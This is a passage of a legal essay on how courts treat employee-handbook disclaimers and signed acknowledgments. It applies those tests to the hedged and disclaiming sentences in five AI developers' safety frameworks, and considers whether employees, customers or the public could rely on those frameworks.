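Rabner was right about the word, but the majority's result depends more on whether staying in a job can count as consent. Although Pfizer made the consequence of staying unusually clear, employees could reject the new terms only by resigning.

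### How far the arbitration cases carry over

CIGNA and Pfizer needed agreement because they wanted employees to give up a right. A handbook disclaimer usually needs only clear notice, so a receipt like Leodori's can help the employer prove that the employee had the page.

A new disclaimer is more like an arbitration clause when the employer has already made a binding promise, because both then take away something the employee already has.

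The Supreme Court of Arizona considered this situation in 1999. ITT, a defence contractor, had promised in its handbooks to lay off hourly workers in reverse order of seniority. In the 1989 edition it added a disclaimer and a reservation clause to the welcome statement, and employees signed an acknowledgment that they had received and understood the new handbook and would comply with it. Four years later ITT dropped the seniority rule and laid off six long-serving workers before newer colleagues.

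In *Demasse v. ITT Corporation*, Feldman assumed that the seniority rule had become part of the workers' contracts. On that basis, the 1989 handbook was only an offer to change those contracts. Continuing to work did not count as accepting the offer, because if it had, the workers would have had to quit to keep their rights. The change also required consideration, meaning ITT had to give the workers something in return beyond their existing jobs. Otherwise, Feldman wrote, the employer's "threat to breach its promise of job security" would count as consideration for cancelling that promise.

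*Demasse* and *Skuse* do not directly conflict because they concern different rights, but they treat continued work very differently. The Arizona approach in *Demasse* seems better suited to a promise of job security, since an employee who has to resign to preserve that promise loses the job it protected.

### Two employers who won with signed at-will forms

William Nichols started as a pressman at Progress Printing in Virginia on 20 January 1987. The company promised in the handbook he received not to discharge employees "without just cause" and, with some exceptions, to give at least one written warning. Thirteen days after he started, he and the personnel director signed a separate form in which Nichols acknowledged receiving the handbook and agreed to follow its procedures. The form's next paragraph stated that the employment was at will and that either party could end it at any time.

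Two years later Nichols refused to finish a print job because of a recurring defect the company had not corrected, and the company fired him without a written warning. The trial judge read the at-will paragraph as covering only a thirty-day probationary period and awarded him $9,500. Writing for the Supreme Court of Virginia in *Progress Printing Co., Inc. v. Nichols*, Lacy (1992) reversed the award. She found no mention of probation in the paragraph and held that the form had replaced the handbook's promise, because the company had offered at-will employment and Nichols had accepted by continuing to work.

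Lacy's reasoning is hard to reconcile with Feldman's view that continued work is not acceptance. Feldman distinguished Lacy's case because it concerned two documents, issued thirteen days apart, that set a new employee's terms from the outset. Lacy's reasoning also calls for caution because Virginia's highest court had never adopted the rule that a handbook can bind an employer, and Lacy only assumed that this one might. The company also never told Nichols that the form cancelled the promise of just cause, and a New Jersey court following *Preston* would probably have wanted it to explain that.

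New Jersey employers can win with signed forms too. *Nandy v. Hampton Behavioral Health Center* (2009) is an unpublished decision about Annette Nandy, a nursing supervisor whom the centre dismissed after a confrontation with a subordinate. She argued that it should have used progressive discipline, a series of increasingly serious steps before dismissal. Over the years, however, she had signed four documents:

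- a 1996 job application, in which she accepted that the employer could end her employment at any time without notice or a stated reason
- an acknowledgment, also from 1996, that the policy manual was not a contract
- a 1999 receipt for a handbook with an at-will statement on page three
- an updated application in 2004, on which the words "I have read and agree to the above" appeared directly above her signature

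New Jersey's Appellate Division held that the disclaimers together were clear and prominent enough to defeat Nandy's claim without a trial. Nandy said that when she recommended disciplining others, managers repeatedly told her that they "had to follow 'the policy'". The court answered that the policy described progressive discipline only as a preference and let the centre skip steps. It added that if written disclaimers can defeat an implied promise in a manual, they can also defeat one based on spoken policies.

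Nandy's signatures were good evidence because the forms she signed contained the important words, including two plain statements about dismissal. But the disciplinary policy had its own at-will statement, so the centre might have won with fewer forms.

### Can a signature rescue a poor disclaimer?

A signature can make up for bad placement if the disclaimer is printed directly above it. An employee who signs a short form has little else to look at, so it matters less that the handbook's own disclaimer is on page 38. A general receipt does not have this effect, because it proves only that the employee had the handbook, not that the disclaimer stood out. A federal trial judge found that ITT's 1989 disclaimer was not clear and conspicuous enough, even though employees had signed a statement that they understood the handbook.

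A signature helps much less when the wording is unclear. If a sentence has two reasonable meanings, an employee who signs "I understand" has confirmed one of them without revealing which. McDonald's signature on his job application did not cure the unclear wording of Mobil's disclaimer.

Iowa's courts have been more willing to accept such statements. In *Kavanaugh v. Medical Assoc. Clinic, PC*, an employee had signed a statement that he understood the handbook was not a contract. The trial judge did not think this defeated his claim, but the Iowa Court of Appeals pointed to its earlier holding in *Palmer v. Women's Christian Ass'n* that a similar disclaimer made clear there was no contract. In New Jersey, an employee who signed such a statement could still argue that nobody had told him what the lack of a contract meant for his job.

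### An employer held to its own disclaimer

A disclaimer can also restrict the employer that wrote it, as happened to Raymours. Grant Morgan complained of age discrimination there and, by his account, the company told him to sign a separate arbitration agreement or lose his job. He refused, it dismissed him, and he sued. Raymours then argued that the employee handbook required him to arbitrate anyway.

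Raymours wrote at the front of that handbook that nothing in it created an "obligation of any kind on the part of the Company". Employees acknowledged the handbook electronically, stating that they had received a copy and understood that its rules were "not promissory or contractual in nature". Morgan disputed acknowledging it, but let the court assume he had done so three times.

Fisher (2016), in *Morgan v. Raymours Furniture Company, Inc*, refused to order arbitration for two reasons. The first was estoppel. Raymours could not tell its staff that the rules were not contractual and then claim that Morgan had "contracted away a particular right" through the same rules. The second, from *Leodori*, was that employees who state that they have received and understood a document have not, by doing so, agreed to give up the right to sue.

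The acknowledgment hurt Raymours more than the disclaimer did. Read literally, the disclaimer removed only the company's obligations and left open what obligations employees might have. But Raymours had employees confirm in the acknowledgment that none of the rules were contractual, with no exception for arbitration.

*Is It Time to Update Your Employee Handbook?* (Pepe, 2014) describes *Raymours Furniture Company v. Rossi*, in which a federal court in New Jersey had already reached the same result. The judge objected that the company used page one of its handbook to disclaim any intent to be bound, then tried to enforce a provision more than fifty pages later. Raymours had also reserved the right to change its policies without notice, and the judge would not enforce an arbitration programme that the company could ignore whenever it liked.

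Estoppel kept Raymours from using the handbook against Morgan, but it did not make the company's own promises binding. An employer can avoid this problem by putting the terms it wants to enforce in a separate agreement. Fisher thought Raymours would probably have won if Morgan had signed the one it offered him.

### Employees who never saw the disclaimer

Employers use receipts partly to prevent arguments about who was given what. In *Nandy*, the centre's 2004 handbook also contained an at-will statement, but the centre had no signed receipt for it and Nandy denied having received it. The judges therefore assumed, for the purpose of ruling without a trial, that she had not. They treated her more generously than the court treated the employee in *Nicosia*, where pages the employee had not seen still counted against the employee because the company had distributed the manual widely. The assumption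 did not change the result in *Nandy* because she had signed so many other documents.

Under ordinary contract law, people cannot accept an offer they do not know about. For example, someone who gives the police information without having heard of a reward often cannot claim it. In *Anderson v. Douglas & Lomason Co*, Ternus (1995) made an exception for handbooks that employees receive but do not read, because an employer issues the same standard terms to a whole group of employees. Anderson could therefore rely on promises he had not read, but the unread disclaimer still defeated his claim.

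### The objection that nobody reads what they sign

Arguably, an acknowledgment often proves only that an employee wanted to finish the paperwork. CIGNA suspected that employees were putting its handbooks in drawers, and the appeal court in *Skuse* accepted as common knowledge that people skim digital documents. Patterson conceded that employees cannot always read every work email carefully, but held that this would not have excused Skuse, who did not claim to have missed the emails. Patterson relied on the general rule that "one who does not choose to read a contract before signing it" cannot later escape its burdens.

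A California appeal court applied a similar rule to a handbook, according to SHRM, an association for human resources professionals. An employee had signed an acknowledgment that he was bound by the handbook's provisions and responsible for reading them. The court held that he had agreed to the handbook's arbitration clause and that the employer did not have to point it out to him.

The rule makes sense because without it anyone could escape a contract by claiming not to have read it. But Patterson took her quotation from *Henningsen v. Bloomfield Motors, Inc.*, a 1960 decision in which the same court refused to enforce a car manufacturer's disclaimer of nearly all warranties. Justice Albin, who agreed with the result in *Skuse*, used *Henningsen* to make the opposite point. The car buyers had no real choice because the whole industry used similar terms, and he thought arbitration clauses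 might one day raise the same problem.

The duty to read also fits handbook disclaimers less well than it fits contracts, because the prominence test allows for employees who do not read every page. If a signature on a general receipt were enough to make a disclaimer effective, an employer could hide the disclaimer and rely on the receipt. It is fairer to hold employees to the few lines just above their signature, which they can read in less than a minute.

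### Judging an acknowledgment

To judge an acknowledgment, find the exact page or screen that the employee signed or clicked, then ask:

1. **What did the employee sign?** If the disclaimer is printed on the form itself, the signature is good evidence of notice. If the form is only a receipt for a handbook, the disclaimer inside still has to pass the placement check.
2. **When did they sign it?** A form from the first days of a job can help set the original terms. If the employer had already made a binding promise, find out whether the employee received anything in return for giving it up, and whether they did more than keep working.
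3. **Which document was it part of?** Check that the form refers to the edition in dispute. Look for a companion form that the employee left unsigned, and for any statement in the same documents that the rules are not contractual.
4. **What did the employee agree to?** Find the verb (received, read, understood or agreed) and what it applies to. Notice may be enough for a disclaimer that prevents a contract, but an employer that wants someone to give up an existing right should be able to point to words of agreement about that right.

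## Testing the disclaiming sentences in AI safety frameworks

The safety frameworks of five leading AI developers contain no sentence denying legal obligations, whereas almost all employers attach disclaimers to their handbooks. The five frameworks are Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* and xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026). The companies issued these versions between April and July 2026.

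The companies limit their promises less directly. Anthropic denies that certain parts of its policy are commitments, several companies keep the right to change their approach, and all of them hedge. But a developer that ignored a definite promise would have no general disclaimer to rely on. It would have to argue that one of these narrower sentences covered the promise, or that the promise was never definite.

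### Verdicts on eight sentences

The table treats each sentence as if it appeared in an employee handbook. The prominence and clarity columns are based on New Jersey and Wyoming law. The last column is based on Iowa law, under which a disclaimer need not be conspicuous but must clearly deny an obligation and cover the promise in dispute. The verdicts are estimates.

| Sentence | Place | Prominence | Clarity | Iowa |
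|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: safety goals are "not hard commitments" | Page 3, "Introduction" | Probably fails | Passes, for the goals only | Passes, for the goals only |
| Anthropic: "cannot commit" to its industry-wide recommendations | Page 3, repeated on page 4 | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Anthropic: an officer makes "judgment calls" on interpretation | Page 16, "Governance" | Fails | Fails | Fails, denies nothing |
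| Google DeepMind: "may change our approach" | Page 2, "Overview" | Borderline | Passes for revising the text, fails for ignoring it | Same as clarity |
| xAI: "may change our approach" | Page 2, "Introduction" | Probably fails | Passes for revising the text, fails for ignoring it | Same as clarity |
| Google DeepMind: exception for low-risk releases | Page 5, footnote 4 | Probably fails | Fails in New Jersey, probably passes in Wyoming | Passes |
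| OpenAI: safeguards "as appropriate" | Page 11, "Safety mitigations" | No issue | Fails | Fails, denies nothing |
| Meta: security if "commercially practicable" | Page 15, "Risk Thresholds" | No issue | Fails | Fails, denies nothing |

The table leaves out two checks because every sentence fails them. None would meet South Carolina's prescribed form, since none is in capitals or on a first page. None is backed by an acknowledgment either, because the frameworks have no signature line or box to click.

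### Where Anthropic denies a commitment

Anthropic comes closest to a handbook disclaimer. On the first page of text after the cover and contents, it describes its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a set of goals for security, safeguards and other safety work. It ends the paragraph by calling these goals "not hard commitments but rather public goals", toward which it will grade its own progress.

Most people would understand this more easily than Wakefern's "not contractual". It means that the company may miss a goal but will tell the public how it did. The word "hard" is a small weakness, since it suggests that some softer commitment remains. The sentence's placement is a bigger problem, because it has no heading and the company does not repeat it on page 11, where it sets out the rules for the Roadmap. A reader who went straight to that page would learn that the Roadmap is "subject to change", but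 also that the company will "strive to avoid" lowering a goal simply because it cannot reach it.

The denial also covers only the goals. On page 16, Anthropic introduces a list of governance measures with "We commit", and it could not use the denial to escape them, because that sentence plainly refers to the Roadmap. A reader who remembered "not hard commitments" from the introduction might still apply it to these measures.

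Anthropic's disclaimer about its recommendations for the whole industry is better. Its previous policy committed it to reducing the risks of its own models to acceptable levels, whatever other developers did. In February 2026 it dropped that commitment, arguing that if one developer paused alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. Anthropic now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the industry, and says of the latter that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It repeats the point on the next page and puts the two in separate columns of a table on pages 6 to 10. Similar repetition helped Unicover and the hospital in *Clarke*. A reader could hardly miss the disclaimer or fail to understand that Anthropic might release a model that falls short of its own recommendations.

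In one entry in the column for its own plans, Anthropic promises that it "will maintain equally or more robust measures over time" against the misuse of its models for chemical and biological weapons. But it tells readers in a footnote to treat the column as an overview and not as "any separate or additional plans". To hold Anthropic to that promise, a reader would have to find the same commitment elsewhere in the policy or in a related document.

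Anthropic also calls its policy "voluntary" in the opening sentence. That explains why the company wrote the policy but doesn't settle whether the company may ignore it. Employers write handbooks voluntarily too, and courts can still hold them to the text.

The company has used plainer language elsewhere. On its page of updates to the policy, Anthropic (2026) still displays a list of planned safeguards from October 2024 that it introduced as "non-binding descriptions". The same page also lists four ways in which the company "fell short of meeting the full letter" of the policy's requirements, including finishing a round of evaluations three days late. By reporting a three-day delay as a shortfall, the company is treating its policy as something it has to follow. Under the approach in *McDonald*, where the employer's conduct counted as evidence, this reporting would make it harder to argue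 later that the rest of the policy was optional.

### Changing a promise and ignoring it

Google DeepMind ends its overview with a short paragraph on revisions that says, "We may change our approach over time". xAI published almost the same sentence about ten weeks later, at the end of its introduction. In Wyoming, a reservation clause has to be as conspicuous as a disclaimer. Google DeepMind's sentence is more likely to meet that requirement because its paragraph covers a single subject, as in *Hein*, while xAI's is in a paragraph that begins with technical standards. But the page in *Hein* was two-thirds empty, and Google DeepMind's page also has four bullet points and three footnotes.

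The wording causes more difficulty than the placement, because "approach" could mean the document or the company's conduct. If it means the document, the company has to revise the framework before departing from it, whereas if it means conduct, the company may act differently while the old text is still on its website. In both frameworks, the next sentence is about reviewing the framework, which supports the first meaning. A New Jersey court would probably choose that meaning, since the court in *Nicosia* held that a right to change a procedure did not tell employees that the company could skip it.

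xAI comes closer to claiming a right to depart from its text on page 7. After listing safeguards against malicious use, such as training its models to refuse harmful requests, it writes that it "may change its approach from that listed above". Here "approach" clearly refers to what the company does. But the stated purpose is to make "additional improvements", so the sentence would not obviously excuse removing a safeguard to save money.

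Anthropic gives its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, a right to interpret it. The last of six duties in a long sentence on page 16 is "making judgment calls on policy interpretation and application". This may be a routine administrative duty, since someone has to decide what an unclear passage means. If Anthropic tried to use this right against outsiders, the company would have the same problem as Wakefern, which also failed to explain what its right of interpretation allowed.

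Microsoft and Amazon also prepare readers for changes. Microsoft expects that its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) "will be revised significantly over time", and Amazon describes its *Frontier Model Safety Framework* as "a living document". Neither phrase suggests that the company may depart from the current version. Microsoft has even restated one of its promises in firm terms, writing that "we will pause development and deployment" if it identifies a risk it cannot sufficiently mitigate. This statement appears in its entry for the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, which collects developers' accounts of their practices.

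A company that can revise its safety framework has less need to disclaim the promises in it. The first version of Meta's framework, from February 2025, listed "Stop" as the response to a model at the "critical" risk level, and METR quoted this promise to stop development in 2025. In April 2026 Meta changed the response to "Develop with Mitigations" and recorded the change in a log on page 44. Meta may now continue developing such a model if it judges that the safeguards have reduced the risk enough.

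Stelling and colleagues found subtler changes when they compared versions of two other frameworks. In February 2025, xAI committed to notifying law enforcement "immediately" in certain circumstances, but by August the wording was "we may notify". Google DeepMind once wrote that a safety case, a structured argument that a model's risks are acceptable, "will be updated", but changed this to "may be updated if deemed necessary" in version 3.0. Version 3.1, the latest listed on its *Frontier Safety* page, also uses "may". The researchers found no clear justification for these changes, though they caution that looser wording does not prove that the companies' practices have changed.

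They credit Anthropic with explaining at length why it gave up its promise to pause unilaterally. Anthropic also promises to publish each new version on or before the day it takes effect, with a record of the changes. In July 2026, for instance, it disclosed that it would no longer share fully unredacted Risk Reports, its regular assessments of the dangers of its models, with all staff who have regular clearance. It now promises to share them with at least 200 employees. OpenAI allows itself up to 30 days after a material update to publish the changes and its reasons, so its readers could rely on an outdated promise for up to a month.

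### Hedges inside the promises

Since readers see a hedge along with the promise, what matters is how much of the promise it leaves.

OpenAI's commitments vary in strength even within a paragraph. On page 11, it says that it tailors its safeguards to each model "as appropriate", and then that if the remaining risk is too high, "the model is not deployed unless additional mitigation measures are implemented". The hedge lets the company choose its safeguards, but it does not obviously let the company release a model that it considers too dangerous. On page 17, the company says only that it "may solicit and obtain input from external experts", which is no more a promise than Chevron's statement that managers "should" consider length of service.

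In some places the hedges are strongest where the danger is greatest:

- **Meta's security measures.** For models at its second-highest risk level, Meta says it will protect the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft and tampering. For models at the highest level, it will do so only as far as is "technically feasible and commercially practicable". Read literally, the more dangerous model gets the weaker promise. This may be a drafting accident, but nobody outside the company can tell how much expense would make protection impracticable.
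- **xAI's shutdowns.** On page 8 xAI considers what to do if keeping a system running would "materially and unjustifiably" increase a risk. Even after reaching that conclusion itself, the company only "may" shut the system down.
- **Google DeepMind's warnings to governments.** If a model poses "an unmitigated and material risk to overall public safety", Google DeepMind will "aim to share" relevant information with the authorities.

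Numerical commitments can be hedged too. On page 33, Meta sets a standard for releasing models with dangerous biological knowledge. On one test, the model must refuse or answer safely at least 80% of the time, and at least 40% of the time when testers try to defeat its safeguards. These are among the most exact commitments in any of the five frameworks, but Meta introduces them as "an illustrative example", so a reader cannot tell whether the company would hold back a model that scored 75% against the 80% threshold.

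Google DeepMind says in the main text on page 5 that it assesses each new frontier model for dangerous capabilities before first releasing it outside the company. Footnote 4 makes an exception for low-risk releases, such as one to a few trusted testers, where an assessment "may not be conducted" if the "appropriate governance function" accepts the remaining risk. The footnote number beside the word "deployment" gives careful readers some notice, but many people skip footnotes. The phrase "may not be conducted" could also be read as forbidding the assessment, although the context makes that unlikely. New Jersey courts would probably object to the specialist language. Courts in Wyoming and Iowa would be more likely to accept it, because the exception covers exactly the promise in the main text.

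When Anthropic describes its safeguards in a Risk Report, it promises either to keep its practices in line with that description or to "track and report noteworthy changes and deviations". This is a clearer way to remain flexible, because readers know that Anthropic may depart from its plans but has promised to report noteworthy departures.

### The promises that remain

Without a general disclaimer, the definite promises stand as written. The most important ones concern the release of dangerous models:

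- xAI "will only proceed" with developing or releasing a model if it determines that the risks are acceptable.
- Google DeepMind says that external releases of models with dangerous capabilities happen "only after" an internal body accepts the remaining risk.
- Meta refers on page 16 to "our commitment to implement mitigations" once a model crosses a risk threshold.

These sentences contain no "may" or "aim to", but each depends on the company's own view of what is acceptable, which leaves the company considerable freedom even without a disclaimer. A developer that released a model without making any decision about the risk would break its promise, but one that made a careless decision could argue that it had kept its promise.

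The promises about procedure and staff leave less room for argument. Anthropic says it will publish a Risk Report every three to six months, protect employees who report breaches of the policy from retaliation, and not use non-disparagement agreements to discourage people from raising safety concerns in public. An outsider could check whether the reports appear on schedule, and an employee would recognize a breach of the other two promises without technical expertise. Meta also says that employees who report breaches in good faith "will be explicitly protected" from retaliation, although this is part of a reporting procedure it is still developing.

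These staff promises resemble ordinary handbook terms more than anything else in the frameworks does. None of the eight sentences in the table would clearly limit them. The sentence on the officer's right of interpretation comes closest, but a judge who followed *Nicosia* would not expect employees to read it as permission to retaliate against them.

### What Stelling and colleagues found in twelve frameworks

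Evidence from a wider group of companies also suggests that vague promises are more common than open denials. Stelling and colleagues assessed twelve frameworks against criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and supported each of their 780 scores with quotations and reasons. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted the best practice in the group on every criterion would have scored 54%.

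The scores are low partly because the frameworks leave out subjects such as how a company would look for unfamiliar risks. But the researchers also criticised the wording. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" even for actions as important as pausing development. Every company scored below 25% for defining how much risk it would tolerate, because words such as "severe" and "acceptable" came without conditions an outsider could measure. Anthropic and G42, a technology company based in Abu Dhabi, each scored 90% for encouraging staff to speak up, while eight of the twelve companies scored 10% or less.

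Stelling and colleagues conclude that the frameworks are currently more useful to companies for their own learning than to outsiders for holding companies to account. They accept that flexibility can be reasonable when nobody yet knows which safeguards will work. A company can lose points for leaving out a subject or for making a weak commitment, however clearly it states it, so the scores don't measure clarity. Some of the frameworks have changed since they were scored. Meta, for example, has added protections for staff and a much fuller account of its procedures.

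The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, assessed the same five companies' updated frameworks in its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026). It found them fuller than before but said they still had "weak teeth" and sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits and clear rules about who decides.

### Expert readers and promises too vague to disclaim

A safety framework has different readers from an employee handbook. A new warehouse supervisor may never have thought about the difference between "will" and "may", but a regulator or safety researcher looks for it. A footnote could therefore be prominent enough for an audience that reads footnotes. If so, the table is too harsh on Google DeepMind's exception and Anthropic's sentence about its goals.

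The objection holds for prominence but not for clarity. Stelling and colleagues, who are expert readers, went through the frameworks line by line and found the hedges easily, but they still had difficulty predicting what companies would do. Experienced readers can more easily notice the phrase "as appropriate", but they can't tell from it what the company will consider appropriate.

The companies also write for non-experts. OpenAI says on the first page of its framework that it shares what it learns so that "society can make well-informed choices". Anthropic wants the public and its own employees to take its outside reviewers' judgments seriously. A company that invites the public to rely on a document should expect some readers to miss a footnote.

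A developer could also argue that there is often nothing to disclaim, because many sentences in the frameworks contain no definite promise. This argument is strong for the sentences about OpenAI's outside experts and xAI's shutdowns, but weak for "will only proceed" or "We commit". A company that writes "may" in one sentence and "will" in the next seems to have chosen both words carefully, which makes the firmer sentence look more like a promise. NCR faced a similar reading of its policy in Utah and won because of its disclaimer, but these five developers have none.

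### A disclaimer that would pass

The following example is invented. It adapts the *Woolley* formula to a safety framework in about 70 words:

> **We make no promises in this document.** It describes what we currently plan to do about severe risks from our AI models. We may skip any test, safeguard or pause described here, even while this version is in force. We may release a model even if it fails the tests described here. We do not have to give a reason or tell anyone first. We must still follow the laws that apply to us.

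To pass the prominence test, the developer should put this disclaimer in a box at the top of the first page and repeat it beside the rules on releasing models. Its first sentence covers every subject, so readers would not have to ask which promises it includes, as they did in *Maselli*. The third fills the gap in Wakefern's reservation clause by reserving the right to skip steps that are still in force. The text has none of the legal terms that New Jersey courts dislike, and it disclaims enough to satisfy Iowa courts. For South Carolina, the developer would have to put it all in underlined capitals, which would make it harder to read.

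The last sentence is there because a company's disclaimer cannot cancel its legal duties. OpenAI presents its framework as the way it meets its obligations under California and European Union law. If the law requires a company to follow its own framework, the company could not truthfully say it is free to skip steps in it.

Publishing this paragraph would harm a developer even where it was lawful. Anthropic hopes that developers can avoid a "race to the bottom" by showing each other that they take safety seriously. It has promised to match its competitors' precautions if all of those with similarly capable models can make a strong case that they have contained the risks. A rival that had publicly reserved the right to skip its own tests would have trouble making that case. The paragraph could also weaken internal discipline. Anthropic values its public goals partly because they force different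 teams to prioritize safety work over commercial interests, and staff would have less reason to make sacrifices for a document that promises nothing.

Customers, regulators and new recruits would probably also trust the developer less. The developer would lose much the same benefit that the *Woolley* court saw in handbooks. This may explain why none of the five companies has written such a paragraph, although their lawyers could easily have done so.

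A developer could protect itself with fewer drawbacks by disclaiming only the statements it does not intend as commitments. Anthropic's handling of its industry-wide recommendations is a good model because the company separates them from its own plans and states the limit more than once. Google DeepMind could similarly move its exception for low-risk releases from the footnote into the sentence it qualifies. Meta could state whether its 80% standard is a rule or an illustration.

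## Who could rely on a safety framework, and whether the tests would apply

A disclaimer's prominence and clarity matter in court when a claim depends on what someone reasonably believed a company had promised. Employees who sue over a broken promise have to show that they held such a belief. A regulator enforcing a statute usually doesn't have to show this, and a person harmed by an AI system may never have heard of the developer's framework.

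### An employee who reports a breach

The reporting rules in Anthropic's governance section read much like an employee handbook. Staff may report possible breaches of the policy anonymously or by name, and they can choose who receives the report. At least one of the choices is an executive who does not answer to the Responsible Scaling Officer. The company says it will investigate promptly, document what it finds and "protect reporters from retaliation".

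Suppose an engineer works for a fictional developer whose framework has the same wording. She reports, under her own name, that the company released a much more capable model without publishing the risk analysis its framework requires. A month later her manager dismisses her and tells her the report was disloyal. She sues in New Jersey for breach of an implied contract.

She must first identify a definite promise, and the promise not to retaliate is one. It follows the words "We commit", contains no hedge and comes with a procedure. The company has not defined retaliation, but firing someone for making a report is the most obvious example.

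Whether the framework was distributed to employees is a harder question. The company could argue that it wrote the framework for the public and never issued it as terms of employment, which does distinguish it from the manual in *Woolley*. But only staff can use the reporting process, so the promise to protect people who use it must be meant for staff. Any employee can also read the framework on the company's website, and New Jersey courts presume that employees relied on a widely distributed policy.

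The framework has no general disclaimer, so the company would look for one in its employment documents. Suppose the engineer signed a job application like Unicover's, under which either side could end the job at any time, "with or without cause, and with or without notice". That wording covers all three of Chagares's components. If it was printed just above her signature, it should pass both tests.

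The remaining question is the disclaimer's scope, the issue on which the bank in *Maselli* failed. The company would say that "with or without cause" covers every dismissal. The engineer would accept that she was an at-will employee but answer that the company had promised not to fire her for one particular reason. Her reading is sensible because at-will jobs already work this way. An employer can dismiss someone for no reason but not because of their race or sex, and most employees know that. A New Jersey court would probably leave the question to a jury.

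### What Loghry lost by signing

In Wyoming the engineer would face a much less favourable precedent. After Corey Loghry lost her contract claim against Unicover in 1994, she went back to the trial court with a claim based on reliance. Golden (1996) rejected that claim too in *Loghry v. Unicover Corp*.

Loghry was an administrative assistant who had developed a product called the Lighthouse Project. When a competitor announced something similar, Brian Hilt, a vice-president of Unicover's sister company, suspected that her supervisor had leaked information. Hilt asked Loghry for the project files she kept at home. She feared she would lose her job for helping to investigate her own supervisor, but Hilt assured her that she would not, and she handed over the files. The following Monday, Unicover's president learned of the investigation and of Hilt's assurance. He told the supervisor about the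 investigation, and the two decided to dismiss Loghry. She was fired the next morning for disloyalty to the supervisor.

Loghry's claim was promissory estoppel, the theory that Macy had favoured in *McDonald*. Golden held that the disclaimers made her reliance unreasonable as a matter of law, so no jury would consider the claim. On her job application, she had agreed that only the president could change her at-will status, and only in a signed document. Having agreed to that, she "could not then reasonably rely" on Hilt's assurance.

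A valid disclaimer can therefore defeat a later promise as well as stop a handbook from looking like an offer. In *Loghry*, it made a later promise unenforceable, even though the promise was specific and sincere, because the employee should have known not to believe it. The Wyoming Supreme Court cited *Loghry* in 2000 when it repeated that an employer can avoid changes to at-will status with a conspicuous and unambiguous disclaimer.

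The engineer could argue that her case is different because a safety framework comes from the top of the company, whereas Hilt had no power to promise job security. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy and the board approves them. Under Unicover's handbook, only the board could waive at-will terms, so a policy approved by the board might count as a waiver under that clause. The job application is a bigger obstacle because it required a document signed by the president.

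The engineer also has better evidence of reliance than Loghry did. Golden thought that Loghry had given up very little, partly because she had to hand over company documents anyway. The engineer could have reported anonymously, so if she gave her name because the company promised to protect her, she gave up a real safeguard.

Golden's other reasons would still count against her. He wrote that the form had told Loghry she could lose her job for any reason, "even an unfair one", and that nobody could calculate the damages of an employee whom the company was free to dismiss the next day. The second argument is too broad, because it would mean that no promise to an at-will employee about dismissal could ever support a claim for estoppel, however clear the promise and however senior the person who made it.

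California law matters more in practice, since several leading developers have their headquarters there. In *Guz v. Bechtel National, Inc.* (2000), the state's supreme court wrote that a handbook disclaimer does not always settle whether employment is at will. But it noted that courts have generally refused to let an implied promise override an at-will term in a contract the employee signed. The engineer would again have to argue that the promise she relies on is compatible with her at-will status.

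### Protection that a disclaimer cannot remove

The engineer may not need a contract, because the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) bars developers of very large AI models from retaliating against certain employees who report a substantial danger from a catastrophic risk or a violation of the law's rules on frameworks. A large developer violates those rules if it departs from its own statutory framework, so the law protects a covered employee who reports such a departure. The employee needs only reasonable cause to believe that the departure occurred.

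The procedure favours employees. Once an employee shows that the report probably contributed to the dismissal, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed them anyway for legitimate reasons. A court can order temporary relief during the case and award legal fees to an employee who wins.

The at-will form is no defence here, because the duty does not come from a promise by the company. A developer can meet its duty to tell covered employees about these rights by giving them a written notice every year and ensuring that they acknowledge it, whereas employers in the handbook cases collected acknowledgments to prove what employees had given up.

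This protection has two gaps. First, it covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, such as a loss of control that injures someone. Others must use California's general whistleblower law. Second, the law may not enforce the best-known document. Anthropic says that its Responsible Scaling Policy "may serve some regulatory requirements" but that it uses separate documents for requirements that go beyond the policy or differ from it. If an employee reported a breach of the policy that did not also breach the statutory framework, the promise in the policy might be the main protection, and the handbook tests would matter again.

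### Why customers and the public rarely have a contract

People outside the company don't give it work in return for its promises, as employees do. They can read a framework, approve of it and feel safer, but none of that is consideration. A company can make a binding offer to the whole world, as the English Court of Appeal held in *Carlill v. Carbolic Smoke Ball Co.* (1893), in which a manufacturer had promised £100 to anyone who caught influenza after using its product as directed. But that manufacturer had asked people to use the product, whereas a company that publishes a safety framework doesn't ask the public to do anything in return.

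Customers pay the developer, usually under terms of service that are separate from the framework. To enforce the framework, a customer would have to show that it was part of their agreement with the developer, and a court would look first at the terms the customer accepted.

A large business customer is in a better position because it can negotiate. A hospital group might write into its contract that the developer will follow the current framework, and the framework's limiting sentences would then become contract terms. If the group relied only on the published text, it could try promissory estoppel, but a clear disclaimer would make its reliance less reasonable, as in *Loghry*. A judge would probably expect the group's lawyers to find a footnote that a warehouse supervisor might miss, so prominence would matter less than in a handbook case.

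### The framework as evidence of carelessness

A member of the public harmed by an AI system would more naturally sue for negligence, which means failing to take reasonable care and injuring someone as a result. Suppose a developer's model helps a criminal shut down a water company. The developer had identified this danger in its framework and chosen a safeguard, but left the safeguard switched off. The water company could use the framework as evidence that the developer foresaw the risk and considered the safeguard practical, without asking the court to enforce the framework as a promise.

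A sentence such as "this document is not a contract" has little direct bearing on that claim, because the developer's duty of care does not depend on a contract and the water company may never have seen the sentence. It makes no difference whether the sentence was in bold capitals or a footnote. A broader disclaimer could even hurt the developer. If the developer had written that it might skip any test, the water company could argue that the developer knew the test was important and had planned for possibly leaving it out.

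A disclaimer matters more if the injured person relied on the developer to protect them. Someone who voluntarily takes on a protective task can be liable for doing it carelessly, sometimes because others relied on them to do it. A prominent statement that nobody should rely on the developer's tests might rebut a claim of reliance, at least if the injured person had read it.

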